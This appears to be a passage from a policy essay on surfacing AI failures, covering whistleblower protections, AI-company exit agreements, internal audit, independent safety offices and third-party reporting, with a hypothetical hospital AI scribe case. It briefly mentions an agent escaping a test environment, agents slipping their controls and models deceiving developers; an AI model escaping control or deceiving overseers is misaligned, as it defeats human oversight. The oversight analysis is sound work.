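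Oelrich notes in *Intention without action* (2021) that researchers have long worried that answers to hypothetical questions don't predict real whistleblowing, but had hardly tested this since 2005. A survey that asked AI engineers whether they would report a hidden failure would have the same weakness. It would be more useful to ask whether they had ever seen one and what they did about it.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested whether fear of retaliation keeps employees quiet by studying large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly without changing how dangerous the workplace is. When benefits rose, employees filed more complaints with the workplace safety regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, which suggests that at least some of the extra complaints were valid.

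The effect of higher unemployment benefits on reporting appeared mainly at companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations. A state might raise benefits while its workplaces are getting more dangerous for other reasons, but a general rise in danger wouldn't easily explain that pattern. The study is good evidence that the cost of retaliation affects reporting. It is weaker evidence about AI developers, whose engineers may have far more to lose than unemployment benefits could replace.

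Laws against retaliation can also make workplaces safer. US employers can normally fire people without giving a reason, but many states adopted an exception for employees who blow the whistle or claim compensation for an injury. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024) found in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* that the exception substantially reduced injuries and explains 14% of the decline in fatal injury rates from 1979 to 1994. The exception also protected injury claims, so the improvement can't be attributed to whistleblowing alone. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 led employees to expose more fraud, but they had few cases from after the law passed.

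Potential whistleblowers face obstacles besides fear. Heese and Leonelli (2025) write in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that employees often don't know that a regulator accepts tips, or doubt that it will investigate what they report.

### Paying for information

Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reveals a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Such frauds are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. The difference remained after they accounted for regulation and the number of management layers in each company, but health care may differ in other ways.

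Later research gives stronger evidence about cause. In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied what happened after appeals court decisions increased the rewards for whistleblowing. Whistleblowers filed more lawsuits, and the government investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the suits. If the larger rewards had mostly attracted weak claims, that share would probably have fallen.

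In their study of costs, Dey and colleagues estimate that a whistleblower can expect a reward of about $140,000, enough to replace more than 20 years of estimated lost income. The False Claims Act would cover an AI developer's hidden failure only if the company had made a false claim for government money, for example by selling an agency a system while hiding faults it knew about.

### Internal hotlines

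Public companies in the United States have had to provide an internal whistleblowing system since 2002. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyzed nearly two million reports made to more than 1,000 of these companies, using data from NAVEX Global, which sells such systems. Of these reports, 54.9% concerned personnel matters such as discrimination and harassment, 8.1% concerned workplace safety, and 0.7% concerned accounting.

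Companies that received more internal whistleblower reports later had fewer material lawsuits and paid less in government fines. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives figures from an earlier version of the study. The figures are for companies one standard deviation apart in their use of internal reporting systems, which is roughly the gap between an average company and one that ranks above five in six others.

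| | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total settlements | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

A busy hotline may help managers fix problems before anyone sues, or well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer rules. In the earlier version, companies whose accounts showed signs of manipulated earnings used their reporting systems less, which fits either explanation. The researchers controlled for other differences between companies, but hotlines weren't assigned at random, so the study can't establish how much of the difference they caused. Still, it suggests that a company with many internal reports is not necessarily in more trouble, as Edmondson's study of nursing units also found.

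### OpenAI's exit agreements

Some AI companies have discouraged employees from speaking out even after they leave. In 2024, OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity that he had already earned (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

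OpenAI backed down after news coverage of the agreements. It said it would not cancel former employees' vested equity and released most of them from the promise.

The sum at stake for Kokotajlo was about 14 times the $140,000 that a False Claims Act whistleblower can expect. The non-disparagement agreement also had a broader reach than ordinary retaliation, since a company can retaliate only after it learns who spoke, while the agreement discourages every critical remark in advance, including remarks about routine failures that nobody would call wrongdoing. Many people who signed may have had nothing to report, so the number of agreements wouldn't measure how many failures stayed hidden.

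In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. OpenAI's policy change partly addressed the first complaint, but only for OpenAI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still lists restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements among the alleged practices that deter AI employees from coming forward.

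### Dangerous but lawful conduct

Most US laws that protect private-sector whistleblowers cover reports of particular kinds of illegal conduct. Merken and Scarcella note that developers often have no clear duty to disclose alarming behavior they find in testing. An employee who reveals such behavior may therefore not be reporting a violation, and these laws may not protect them.

Sayidali and colleagues illustrate this with the Hugging Face breach. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen that an agent might escape the test environment and had warned a government agency, it is unclear whether current law would have protected them.

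California's SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents at developers of the most powerful models. The policy report by Bommasani and colleagues had recommended clear whistleblower protections as a way to learn more than developers choose to publish. Under SB 53, covered employees can report a specific and substantial danger if it arises from a catastrophic risk, the same high bar that appears in the law's rules on incident reports. They can also report breaches of the law itself. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, which could make reporting feel less futile.

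In November 2025, the European Union's AI Office opened its own channel for people who work for or with a developer of general-purpose AI models. They can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously and answer follow-up questions. The EU's general protection against retaliation was due to cover these reports from August 2026. This channel is also limited to suspected breaches of the law, but the AI Act imposes more duties on developers than US law does, so more conduct can count as a breach.

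The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would go further by protecting reports of any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security, even if no one broke a law.

| | SB 53 | EU channel | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could report | Certain staff of developers of the most powerful models | People who work for or with developers of general-purpose models | Employees and contractors of almost any business, including former ones |
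| What they could report | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Substantial and specific dangers, breaches of federal law related to AI, and security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI |
| Who could receive the report | California's attorney general, federal authorities, certain people in the company | The AI Office | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, certain people in the company |

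SB 53 would not protect the analyst on the hospital's AI team, because a hospital doesn't develop frontier models. The Senate bill might, since it covers the use of AI as well as its development. One missing allergy might not count as a substantial danger, but 40 complaints that the team had dismissed could. The bill would not protect her if she gave the cases to a journalist or a public incident database.

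An employee who won a case under the bill would get their job back, double their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. No contract could waive these rights. The bill also bars retaliation against former employees, so a company that canceled a former employee's equity over a protected report would probably violate it. Doubling lost pay would do little for an employee who mainly lost equity, and what that employee recovered would depend largely on how courts calculated the rest of the compensation.

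Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health, education, labor and pensions committee. MeriTalk reported plans for a companion bill in the House. Legisletter's *S. 1792* listed no further action on the Senate bill as of June 5, 2026. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

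*Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, 2026) announced another proposal in October, a bill to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction. Because the commission can pursue companies that make misleading claims about safety, such a law could help an employee who knows that an AI developer's public claims are false. It would help less if the developer had made no public claims.

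### Recent cases at AI companies

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised child-safety concerns. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that the firing was unrelated to her concerns.

In June, engineer Devin Kim sued his former employer, Elon Musk's AI company xAI. He says the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and discriminatory bias in its chatbot Grok (Law360, *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*). He also alleges that his attempts to put guardrails on Grok's development made him a target for the company's leaders (Dunya News, *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*, 2026).

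Outsiders can't determine the motive in either case from the timing alone. Someone who raises concerns can also be guilty of misconduct, and a company that wants to silence a critic can look for misconduct to punish. It would help to know how the company treated other employees who were accused of similar behavior but had raised no safety concerns. A court can order the company to produce its records of those cases, but private arbitration would probably keep them from the public. The Senate bill would stop employers from forcing whistleblowers into arbitration.

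Other employees resign before they speak. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes researchers who publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February. Resigning removes the threat of dismissal, but former employees can't see what happens inside the company after they leave, and confidentiality agreements may still limit what they can disclose about their time there.

### Mistakes, trade secrets and rewards

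Whistleblowers can be wrong, and some may be dishonest. Stubben and Welch mention that an employee who expects to be fired might file a frivolous complaint to gain legal protection. Evidence from other fields is fairly reassuring, since Dyck and colleagues found a smaller share of weak lawsuits in health care than elsewhere, despite the large rewards there. But errors could be more common and more expensive in AI, because a claim that a model might deceive its developer could take months to test, while an inspector can check an unguarded machine in an afternoon. The Senate bill would protect people whose mistaken belief is reasonable, but not those who knowingly make a false claim.

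Companies also have legitimate secrets. A leaked description of a security flaw could help attackers, and a leaked training method could help competitors. Limiting protection to reports made to officials, Congress and people inside the company reduces this danger. Most failures can also be exposed without revealing the most sensitive material. The analyst would need to show the 40 complaints and how the team had closed them, but not the scribe's code. The drawback of limiting protection this way is that she has no protected way to warn patients if the officials do nothing.

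Large rewards could also discourage employees from giving their employer a chance to fix the problem. An employee entitled to a share of the recovered money might wait for the damage to grow. Stubben and Welch found that accounting complaints made up a smaller share of internal reports after 2010, when Congress created rewards for external whistleblowers. Employees may have taken those complaints outside the company, but the share would also fall if other complaints increased. A reward program could reduce the conflict by letting employees report internally first without losing the place in line they would have had by going straight to the regulator.

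### Why routine failures seldom come out this way

The chance that someone will reveal a secret depends on how many people know it. If n people know and each independently has a chance s of speaking, then

chance that at least one speaks = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

In the earlier model of the hospital's AI team, the team began to report failures once the chance of exposure reached 25%. The table shows how that compares for secrets of different sizes:

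| People who know | Chance of exposure if each has a 1% chance of speaking | Chance each person needs for exposure to reach 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 9% |
| 30 | 26% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.3% |

More than 100 Cruise employees knew that a robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian, so the secret would have been hard to keep even if each of them was unlikely to speak. Perhaps only three people know about a particular missing allergy, which makes that secret easier to keep. But employees don't decide independently. They may fear the same manager, or each may wait for a colleague to go first, so the estimated chance that someone in a large group will speak is probably too high.

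People also have less reason to risk reporting routine failures. A physician who corrects an AI-written draft has seen a small error and no wrongdoing, and few people would endanger a career over that. Dyck and colleagues' study of fraud can't show how often employees reveal minor problems, because every case in it was large enough to produce a substantial settlement.

Whistleblowing works best against deliberate concealment, which requires someone to know what is being hidden. If the AI team sincerely believes that careless physicians cause the missing allergies, it has no secret to reveal. The same is true if the hospital's definition of an incident excludes near misses, or if nobody has noticed the omissions. Even if the analyst took her 40 complaints to a regulator, the regulator would still need the scribe's drafts and recordings of the visits to count the allergies the tool had left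 out.

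## Separating reporting from promotion inside an organization

The analyst who found 40 dismissed complaints has to risk her job only because her own team decides how to interpret them. The hospital could give that decision to someone else. Structural separation means giving promotion and reporting to people with different superiors, budgets or employers. Everyone inside one hospital has the same employer, so separation there depends on who supervises the reporting staff and whose budget pays for them.

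### Six questions to ask

An office with "safety" in its name may still depend on the people whose failures it reports. An outsider can find out by asking six questions and checking the answers against budgets, job descriptions, login permissions and old cases. A redesign of the invented hospital might change the answers like this:

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays the reporting staff? | The AI director, from the rollout budget | The patient safety director, from a budget only the board can cut |
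| Whom do they answer to? | The AI director | The patient safety director, who answers to a board committee |
| Do they see raw logs and complaints? | The AI team sees them and gives everyone else a summary | The patient safety office receives every complaint and can open drafts and recordings |
| Who decides attribution? | The AI team | A patient safety reviewer, after hearing the AI team and the physician |
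| Who may file a report outside? | The lawyers, relying on the AI team's account | The patient safety director, who takes legal advice but needs nobody's approval |
| Who can stop the rollout? | The AI director | The AI director or the patient safety director, and only the board committee can overrule a stop |

Before the redesign, the AI team closed the complaint about the missing penicillin allergy as a review error by the physician. After the redesign, a reviewer listens to the recording, hears the patient mention penicillin, and records both that the scribe omitted the allergy and that the physician failed to correct the note. The AI team gets the complaint the same day, so it can still press the vendor for a fix.

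An organization that separates only some of the steps in reporting can still underreport failures. If the AI team receives 40 complaints and forwards only 10, even a fair reviewer can classify only those 10. If the reviewer sees all 40 but the AI director sets her salary, she has a reason to be lenient. And if only the lawyers may file reports, all 40 complaints may be recorded accurately but never reported outside the organization.

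Some of these powers are hard to judge from records alone. If the reviewer has agreed with the AI team in 100 cases out of 100, the team may be scrupulous, or she may be signing whatever it sends her. The hospital could ask a second reviewer to judge 20 of those cases without seeing the first reviewer's decisions.

### Three lines and internal audit

Many large companies already divide responsibility for risk in a similar way, using the "three lines" model described in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022). The first line is the operating teams, who provide the product and manage its risks. The second line is the risk oversight staff, who help the operating teams and also challenge them. The third line is the internal auditors, who check the work of both and report to the board of directors rather than to management.

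At the hospital, the AI team would be the first line and the patient safety office the second. An internal auditor would pull a sample of closed complaints, rather than classify the allergy case herself, check whether the patient safety office had classified them properly, and tell the board what she found.

The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said their organization used it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Some evidence supports internal audit on its own. In a survey of 37 audit heads at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a bigger fall in risk than managers of units without an audit. The sample is small, though, and managers who have just passed an audit may feel safer even if the risk hasn't fallen.

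Critics of this oversight model say that oversight staff are often too close to the people who make the profits, lack the skills to challenge them, and may not realize that they see only what the operating teams choose to show them. When several groups are in charge of risk, each may also assume that another is dealing with it.

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues for internal audit at companies that build the most capable AI models. Outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer can tell the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit can tell it how reliable that estimate is. The people who develop a model often test it too, so they may unintentionally play down a worrying result. An auditor could sit in when they discuss test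 results and question how they interpret them.

Worried employees could also go to auditors, whom they might trust more than a department that reports to the executives. The analyst could have taken her 40 complaints to an auditor without going public or to her own boss.

Schuett concedes that audits slow things down, that executives often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI. Based on public information up to 2024, no frontier developer seemed to have its own internal audit function. Large technology companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, did have one, but that doesn't mean Alphabet's auditors examine how DeepMind handles model failures.

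What an auditor may look at probably matters more than whether the company has one. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish four kinds of information:

| Kind of information | Examples | What the hospital's auditor would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Policies, organization charts | The hospital has a complaints procedure |
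| Procedural | Internal reports, descriptions of controls | The AI team reports few tool failures |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records | The team closed 40 similar complaints as user errors |
| Technical | Logs, code, test results | The scribe dropped the allergy from the draft |

The last column applies their scheme to the hospital. An auditor confined to the first two rows could honestly give the AI team a clean report. Gomez and colleagues warn that technical access also creates a security risk, because an auditor with full access could leak anything they read. They suggest that an in-house head of audit bring in outside specialists and give them tiered access. A yearly audit could also come three models late, because frontier companies release a major model roughly every 110 days.

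### The drug safety officer

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires every company licensed to market a medicine to have a "qualified person" for drug safety permanently available. This person must live and work in the EU, and sets up and maintains the company's system for collecting and assessing reports of side effects. The company must give regulators the person's name and contact details.

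The qualified person needs power as well as a title. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 520/2012* (2012) requires the company to ensure that this person has "sufficient authority" to influence both the safety work and the system that controls its quality. The company must define the post in a job description, show it on an organization chart, arrange a backup and list any tasks the person delegates. It must also keep records that let an inspector trace each decision about a safety concern, including its date and how the company reached it. People with no direct involvement in the work must audit it regularly.

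The rules are weaker on some of the six questions. The company still appoints and pays the officer. In 2020, the provisions on the post didn't specify whom the officer must answer to or forbid the company to give the same person commercial duties. The audit report goes to the managers responsible for whatever the auditors examined, who have the most reason to suppress it. But the company must note the main findings in a file that inspectors can demand at any time, and it may remove the note only after fixing the problem.

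A hospital could adopt the idea simply by making one person responsible for reporting AI failures and giving that person's name to staff, the vendor and the regulator. That would help when everyone assumes somebody else has filed a report. But if the person has no access to the logs, they may become one more convenient person to blame.

### Boeing's authorized representatives

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees do some of its certification work. At Boeing, these authorized representatives were supposed to represent the FAA's interests while Boeing paid their salaries. Congress scrutinized the arrangement after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

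The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes an internal Boeing survey from November 2016. More than 520 people in the certification program took part. Of the representatives who responded, 39% thought they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of those, or about 31% of the responding representatives, had experienced it more than once. In their comments, employees mentioned heavy workloads, schedule pressure and the "dual role" of people who were both representatives and Boeing's own technical experts.

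Boeing's chief executive at the time, Dennis Muilenburg, told Congress that 97% of employees in the survey understood how to report undue pressure. The committee's leaders, DeFazio and Larsen, noted in a letter to colleagues that 29% of respondents worried about the consequences of reporting it. Muilenburg's figure is good evidence that reporting channels weren't missing, but it makes the other results look worse, because employees who knew how to report pressure were still worried about doing so.

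The survey measured perceived pressure, not whether representatives approved anything unsafe, and Bloomberg reported that it covered a range of airliners, not just the MAX. Nobody asked FAA engineers the same questions, and they may feel pressure too. But according to Business Jet Traveler, the committee also documented several cases in which authorized representatives did not pass safety information to the FAA. The FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation about possible undue pressure, in June 2019 and March 2020 (Claims Journal (2020) took the dates from a congressional letter).

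Congress changed some of the arrangement in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now has to approve new representatives individually, and supervisors at makers of large airliners can be fined for interfering with their work. The law directly addresses the dual role by counting conflicting company duties as interference. Boeing also reorganized how it manages the representatives. An expert panel set up under the same law reported in 2024 that the reorganization had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings.

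### NASA's safety office

On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit the wing during launch. Foam had been coming off for 22 years, and managers had come to misclassify the strikes as a maintenance issue.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blames NASA's organization as much as the foam that struck the shuttle. Each program decided how much safety work to "buy" from the safety offices at NASA's field centers, so the safety experts depended for their livelihoods on the programs they oversaw. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the center, the shuttle program and headquarters. He ran a safety review before each launch on behalf of headquarters while also advising the program on safety, so he had to provide, in the board's words,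 "an independent assessment of his own activities".

NASA had received this criticism before. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission told the agency to create an independent safety office. NASA created one at headquarters, but its head lacked direct authority over safety work elsewhere, and the field offices still drew on other budgets. In 1990 Congress's auditors recommended central funding, which NASA still hadn't adopted by 2003. In 2002 a task force said that no independent safety office had the power to halt a critical part of a mission, and proposed giving one a "third key" without which a launch couldn't go ahead.

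The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also describes overconfidence, tight schedules and a structure so complicated that information got lost in it, so the funding alone does not explain the accident. The board thought that cost and schedule pressure could unintentionally influence safety discussions, which fits the experiments in which auditors came to believe what suited their clients.

The board called for a technical authority independent of the shuttle program to control safety requirements and any exceptions to them, and for an independently funded safety organization. Warwick quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." NASA's administrator promised to comply fully, according to PBS (2003). In 2003 the agency opened the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which has its own budget and can run its own tests. NASA's later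 management rules gave engineering and safety officials a line of authority and funding separate from the programs they check.

The shuttle then flew 22 more times without losing a crew. This is weak evidence that the changes worked, because even at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row is about 68% ((111/113)²²).

### What AI companies have published

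AI companies have published more about who decides whether a model is too dangerous to release than about who decides what counts as a failure. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigns an internal Safety Advisory Group to review evidence on severe risks and make recommendations. Management decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* sends plans for handling dangerous capabilities to internal councils.

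The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* comes closer to incident reporting. Staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy to a Responsible Scaling Officer, who updates the board on substantial ones. Complaints about the officer can go to the board. Anthropic had given the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, in October 2024. He knows the models well and has plenty of standing in the company, but he also helps lead the research that produces them. This dual role doesn't show that he handled any complaint unfairly.

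These three documents don't answer most of the six questions for ordinary failures. They don't say who decides whether the model or its user was at fault, who sets that person's pay, or who can veto a report to a regulator. Companies may have good answers that they haven't published. McGregor notes that many already collect complaints and bug reports without calling them incidents, and whoever sorts these reports has much of the power that the hospital's AI team had. He is now working with Arcadia Impact, the organization behind the paper by Gomez and colleagues, on how companies could handle incident records.

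Rules have started to address this. The EU's Code of Practice calls for companies to assign responsibility for checking how they manage the most serious risks, and to report the results to the board or its equivalent. Gomez and colleagues observe that each company decides who does the checking. As of December 2025, they saw little evidence that anyone was checking companies' governance as a whole, rather than particular models and security controls.

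According to Hoefer, the voluntary US guidance of October 2026 asks developers whose AI agent has slipped its controls to keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and strengthen controls before the system resumes work. These logs would let a reviewer check the engineers' account, if the reviewer has access to them. A company that follows the guidance also has to decide who judges whether the controls are strong enough, and an engineer with a release date to meet is a poor choice.

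### Keeping the experts

The main objection to a separate reporting office is that it knows less. At NASA, safety staff who challenged the shuttle program in a meeting usually faced people with more information and better means of analyzing it. A separate office can also lack standing, as the patient safety center at Veterans Affairs found when its overtures about AI led to nothing. Physicians may also bring fewer complaints to people who can't fix the scribe, which is the trade-off between independence and information calculated earlier.

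Much of the objection goes away if engineers remain responsible for fixing failures but no longer decide how to classify them or whether to report them. A complaint about the scribe would go to the AI team and the patient safety office at the same time. The team would start on a repair immediately and write down what it thinks went wrong. The reviewer would read that explanation, check it against the draft and the recording, classify the failure and file the report. If the engineers disagreed, their objection would go in the file with the report.

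This isn't expensive. At half an hour each, 40 complaints would take the reviewer 20 hours.

One weakness of this arrangement is that the engineers' explanation may be the only technical evidence. In the allergy case, anyone can compare the recording with the note, but when an AI agent has deleted a database, a reviewer who can't read the logs will end up restating the engineers' conclusion. So the office needs at least one person who understands the system and doesn't depend on the rollout for pay or promotion. Engineers may also become guarded once they know their words could reach a regulator. Filing the report under the tool's name instead of the engineer's would help a little, but the hospital's lawyers would still worry, with some reason.

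Two US Navy programs suggest that an organization can have both expertise and independence. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board held them up as models for NASA, one for nuclear reactors and one, called SUBSAFE, for preventing flooding in submarines. Both keep authority over technical requirements, and its funding, separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. A program manager can't relax a SUBSAFE requirement without approval from the technical authority and from a separate group that verifies compliance. In the reactor program, the engineers in charge of the requirements are also responsible for safety, and headquarters staff rotate through field jobs to stay familiar with the equipment.

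By 2003 the Navy had run its reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Strict training, generous budgets and a director who serves at least eight years may explain as much of that record as the division of authority does, and the board's comparison can't separate their effects. The Navy's record is still evidence that independent staff can be knowledgeable. Its approach also requires more than a reviewer with a form. A hospital that copied it would let the AI team choose which departments to approach next, but would not let the team decide how many missing allergies are acceptable.

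## Outside bodies that receive, investigate and check reports

Even when reporting staff have their own superior and budget, they work for the same organization as the people whose failures they record. An outside body doesn't, but it can become just as dependent on those people if they choose it and pay its fees. The best experiment on this problem took place in Gujarat, a state in western India where factories used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution.

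### Gujarat's pollution auditors

From 1996, Gujarat required highly polluting factories to have an audit firm measure their emissions and send the readings to the state's pollution board. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit would have cost a typical textile plant about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors evidently did not take all the readings they reported.

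The researchers and the pollution board randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A common fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

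Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For soot and dust from boilers, the two sets of readings from those plants looked like this:

| Reading | Auditors | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Just below it (75% to 100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules reported higher pollution at the plants under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come simply from better auditors joining the new system.

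The plants then polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment, reports a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, but the paper found a clear drop only in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also account for part of the difference. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, probably because honest reports about them were the most likely to bring the board's harshest penalties. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

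### Why the four parts are hard to separate

Every plant under the new rules was subject to all of them, and 473 plants were too few to test each rule separately. The rules also support one another. Even an auditor assigned by a computer can take a bribe if nobody checks his work. If the plant can replace him, he still gains from a reputation for leniency, even when someone does check.

Two findings suggest that checking and paying for accuracy both mattered. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the old system, just when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realized someone might check there too. Neither comparison was randomized, so both are weaker evidence than the main result. A regulator that adopted random assignment alone would be relying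 on a reform that researchers tested only in combination with others.

The experiment also tested reports that are easier to check than reports of AI failures. A second team can measure the same chimney two weeks later, but it can't measure whether a physician or a scribe was more to blame for a missing allergy. The Gujarat auditors' errors look more like fabrication than sincere bias, which might respond less to bonuses. Roughly 30% of the plants also filed no audit in a given year, with no clear difference between the two groups, and making auditors honest doesn't help when no audit takes place.

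Duflo and colleagues estimate the gross cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. According to 3ie (2019), an organization that funds evaluations, in 2012 the pollution board approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks, and it introduced them in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither companies nor officials can choose them. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the rechecks could eventually collude with auditors.

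### How NASA collects reports about aviation

An outside body can also receive reports directly from the people who see failures. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew had a near miss on the approach to Dulles airport, outside Washington. The airline warned only its own pilots, and six weeks later a TWA flight made the same mistake and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA took over collecting the reports the next year because, according to AVweb's *ASRS*, the program needed a neutral and respected third party. The FAA helps pay for the program and grants immunity to people who report, but NASA runs it.

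NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA an account of something unsafe.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes a hazard, NASA may send an alert, without names, to whoever can fix the problem.
3. An analyst may phone the reporter with questions.
4. NASA returns the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, stamped with the date, as proof of filing.
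5. NASA removes all identifying details and destroys the original. Reports that get a full analysis go into a public database.

Pilots who report promptly get limited immunity. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if four conditions hold. The violation must be inadvertent. It must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found that the pilot broke a rule in the previous five years, and the pilot must have filed the report within 10 days. A pilot who isn't sure whether anyone noticed a mistake has a good reason to report it immediately, because the stamped strip can protect the pilot from a penalty.

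NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, compared with about 400 a month when the reporting system began. By the end of 2023, it had issued 7,436 alerts. NASA can't order anyone to fix a problem, but after an alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles International Airport, the airport promised to enlarge and move a painted X.

An outside body would help the hospital most by letting a physician report the missing allergy without going through the AI team, her manager or the lawyers, though she would still have to notice it first.

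### What the aviation system cannot measure

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is good at finding hazards but poor at counting them. The FAA warns that nobody verifies most ASRS reports, that they represent an unknown portion of similar events, and that they generally shouldn't be used to determine trends. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, less than 20% of reports enter the database. In 2020, reports fell 39%, from 107,879 to 65,656, as the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, so the drop is little evidence of whether flying had become safer.

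NASA later tried to count safety incidents by phoning pilots and asking what had happened on their recent flights, instead of waiting for reports. AIN's *Under Pressure NASA Will Release Pilot Safety Survey* (2007) reports that the $11.3 million project surveyed about 24,000 airline pilots and 5,000 private and other non-airline pilots between 2001 and 2004. According to SpaceNews, the survey found more bird strikes, near collisions and runway incursions than other government monitoring did.

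NASA then left the data unused and refused the Associated Press's request for the results. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *No Space for Aviation Safety at NASA* quotes NASA's explanation that the results could affect public confidence in airlines and their "commercial welfare". At a congressional hearing in October 2007, NASA's administrator agreed to release the results and denied any attempt to hide them.

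NASA doesn't sell tickets or regulate airlines, but its independence from the industry was not enough to get bad news published. A duty to publish by a fixed date would have worked better. The results of NASA's survey of pilots had flaws. The National Academies found that 20 pilots accounted for 54% of the 928 reported landings on an occupied runway, and that many pilots seemed to have rounded their answers. But outside experts could criticize the results only after NASA released them.

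### Regulators that stopped promoting an industry

Four well-known regulators once also promoted the industries they regulated. Each lost its promotional duties after a public scandal, an accident or mounting criticism.

| Regulator | What else it did | What changed |
|---|---|---|
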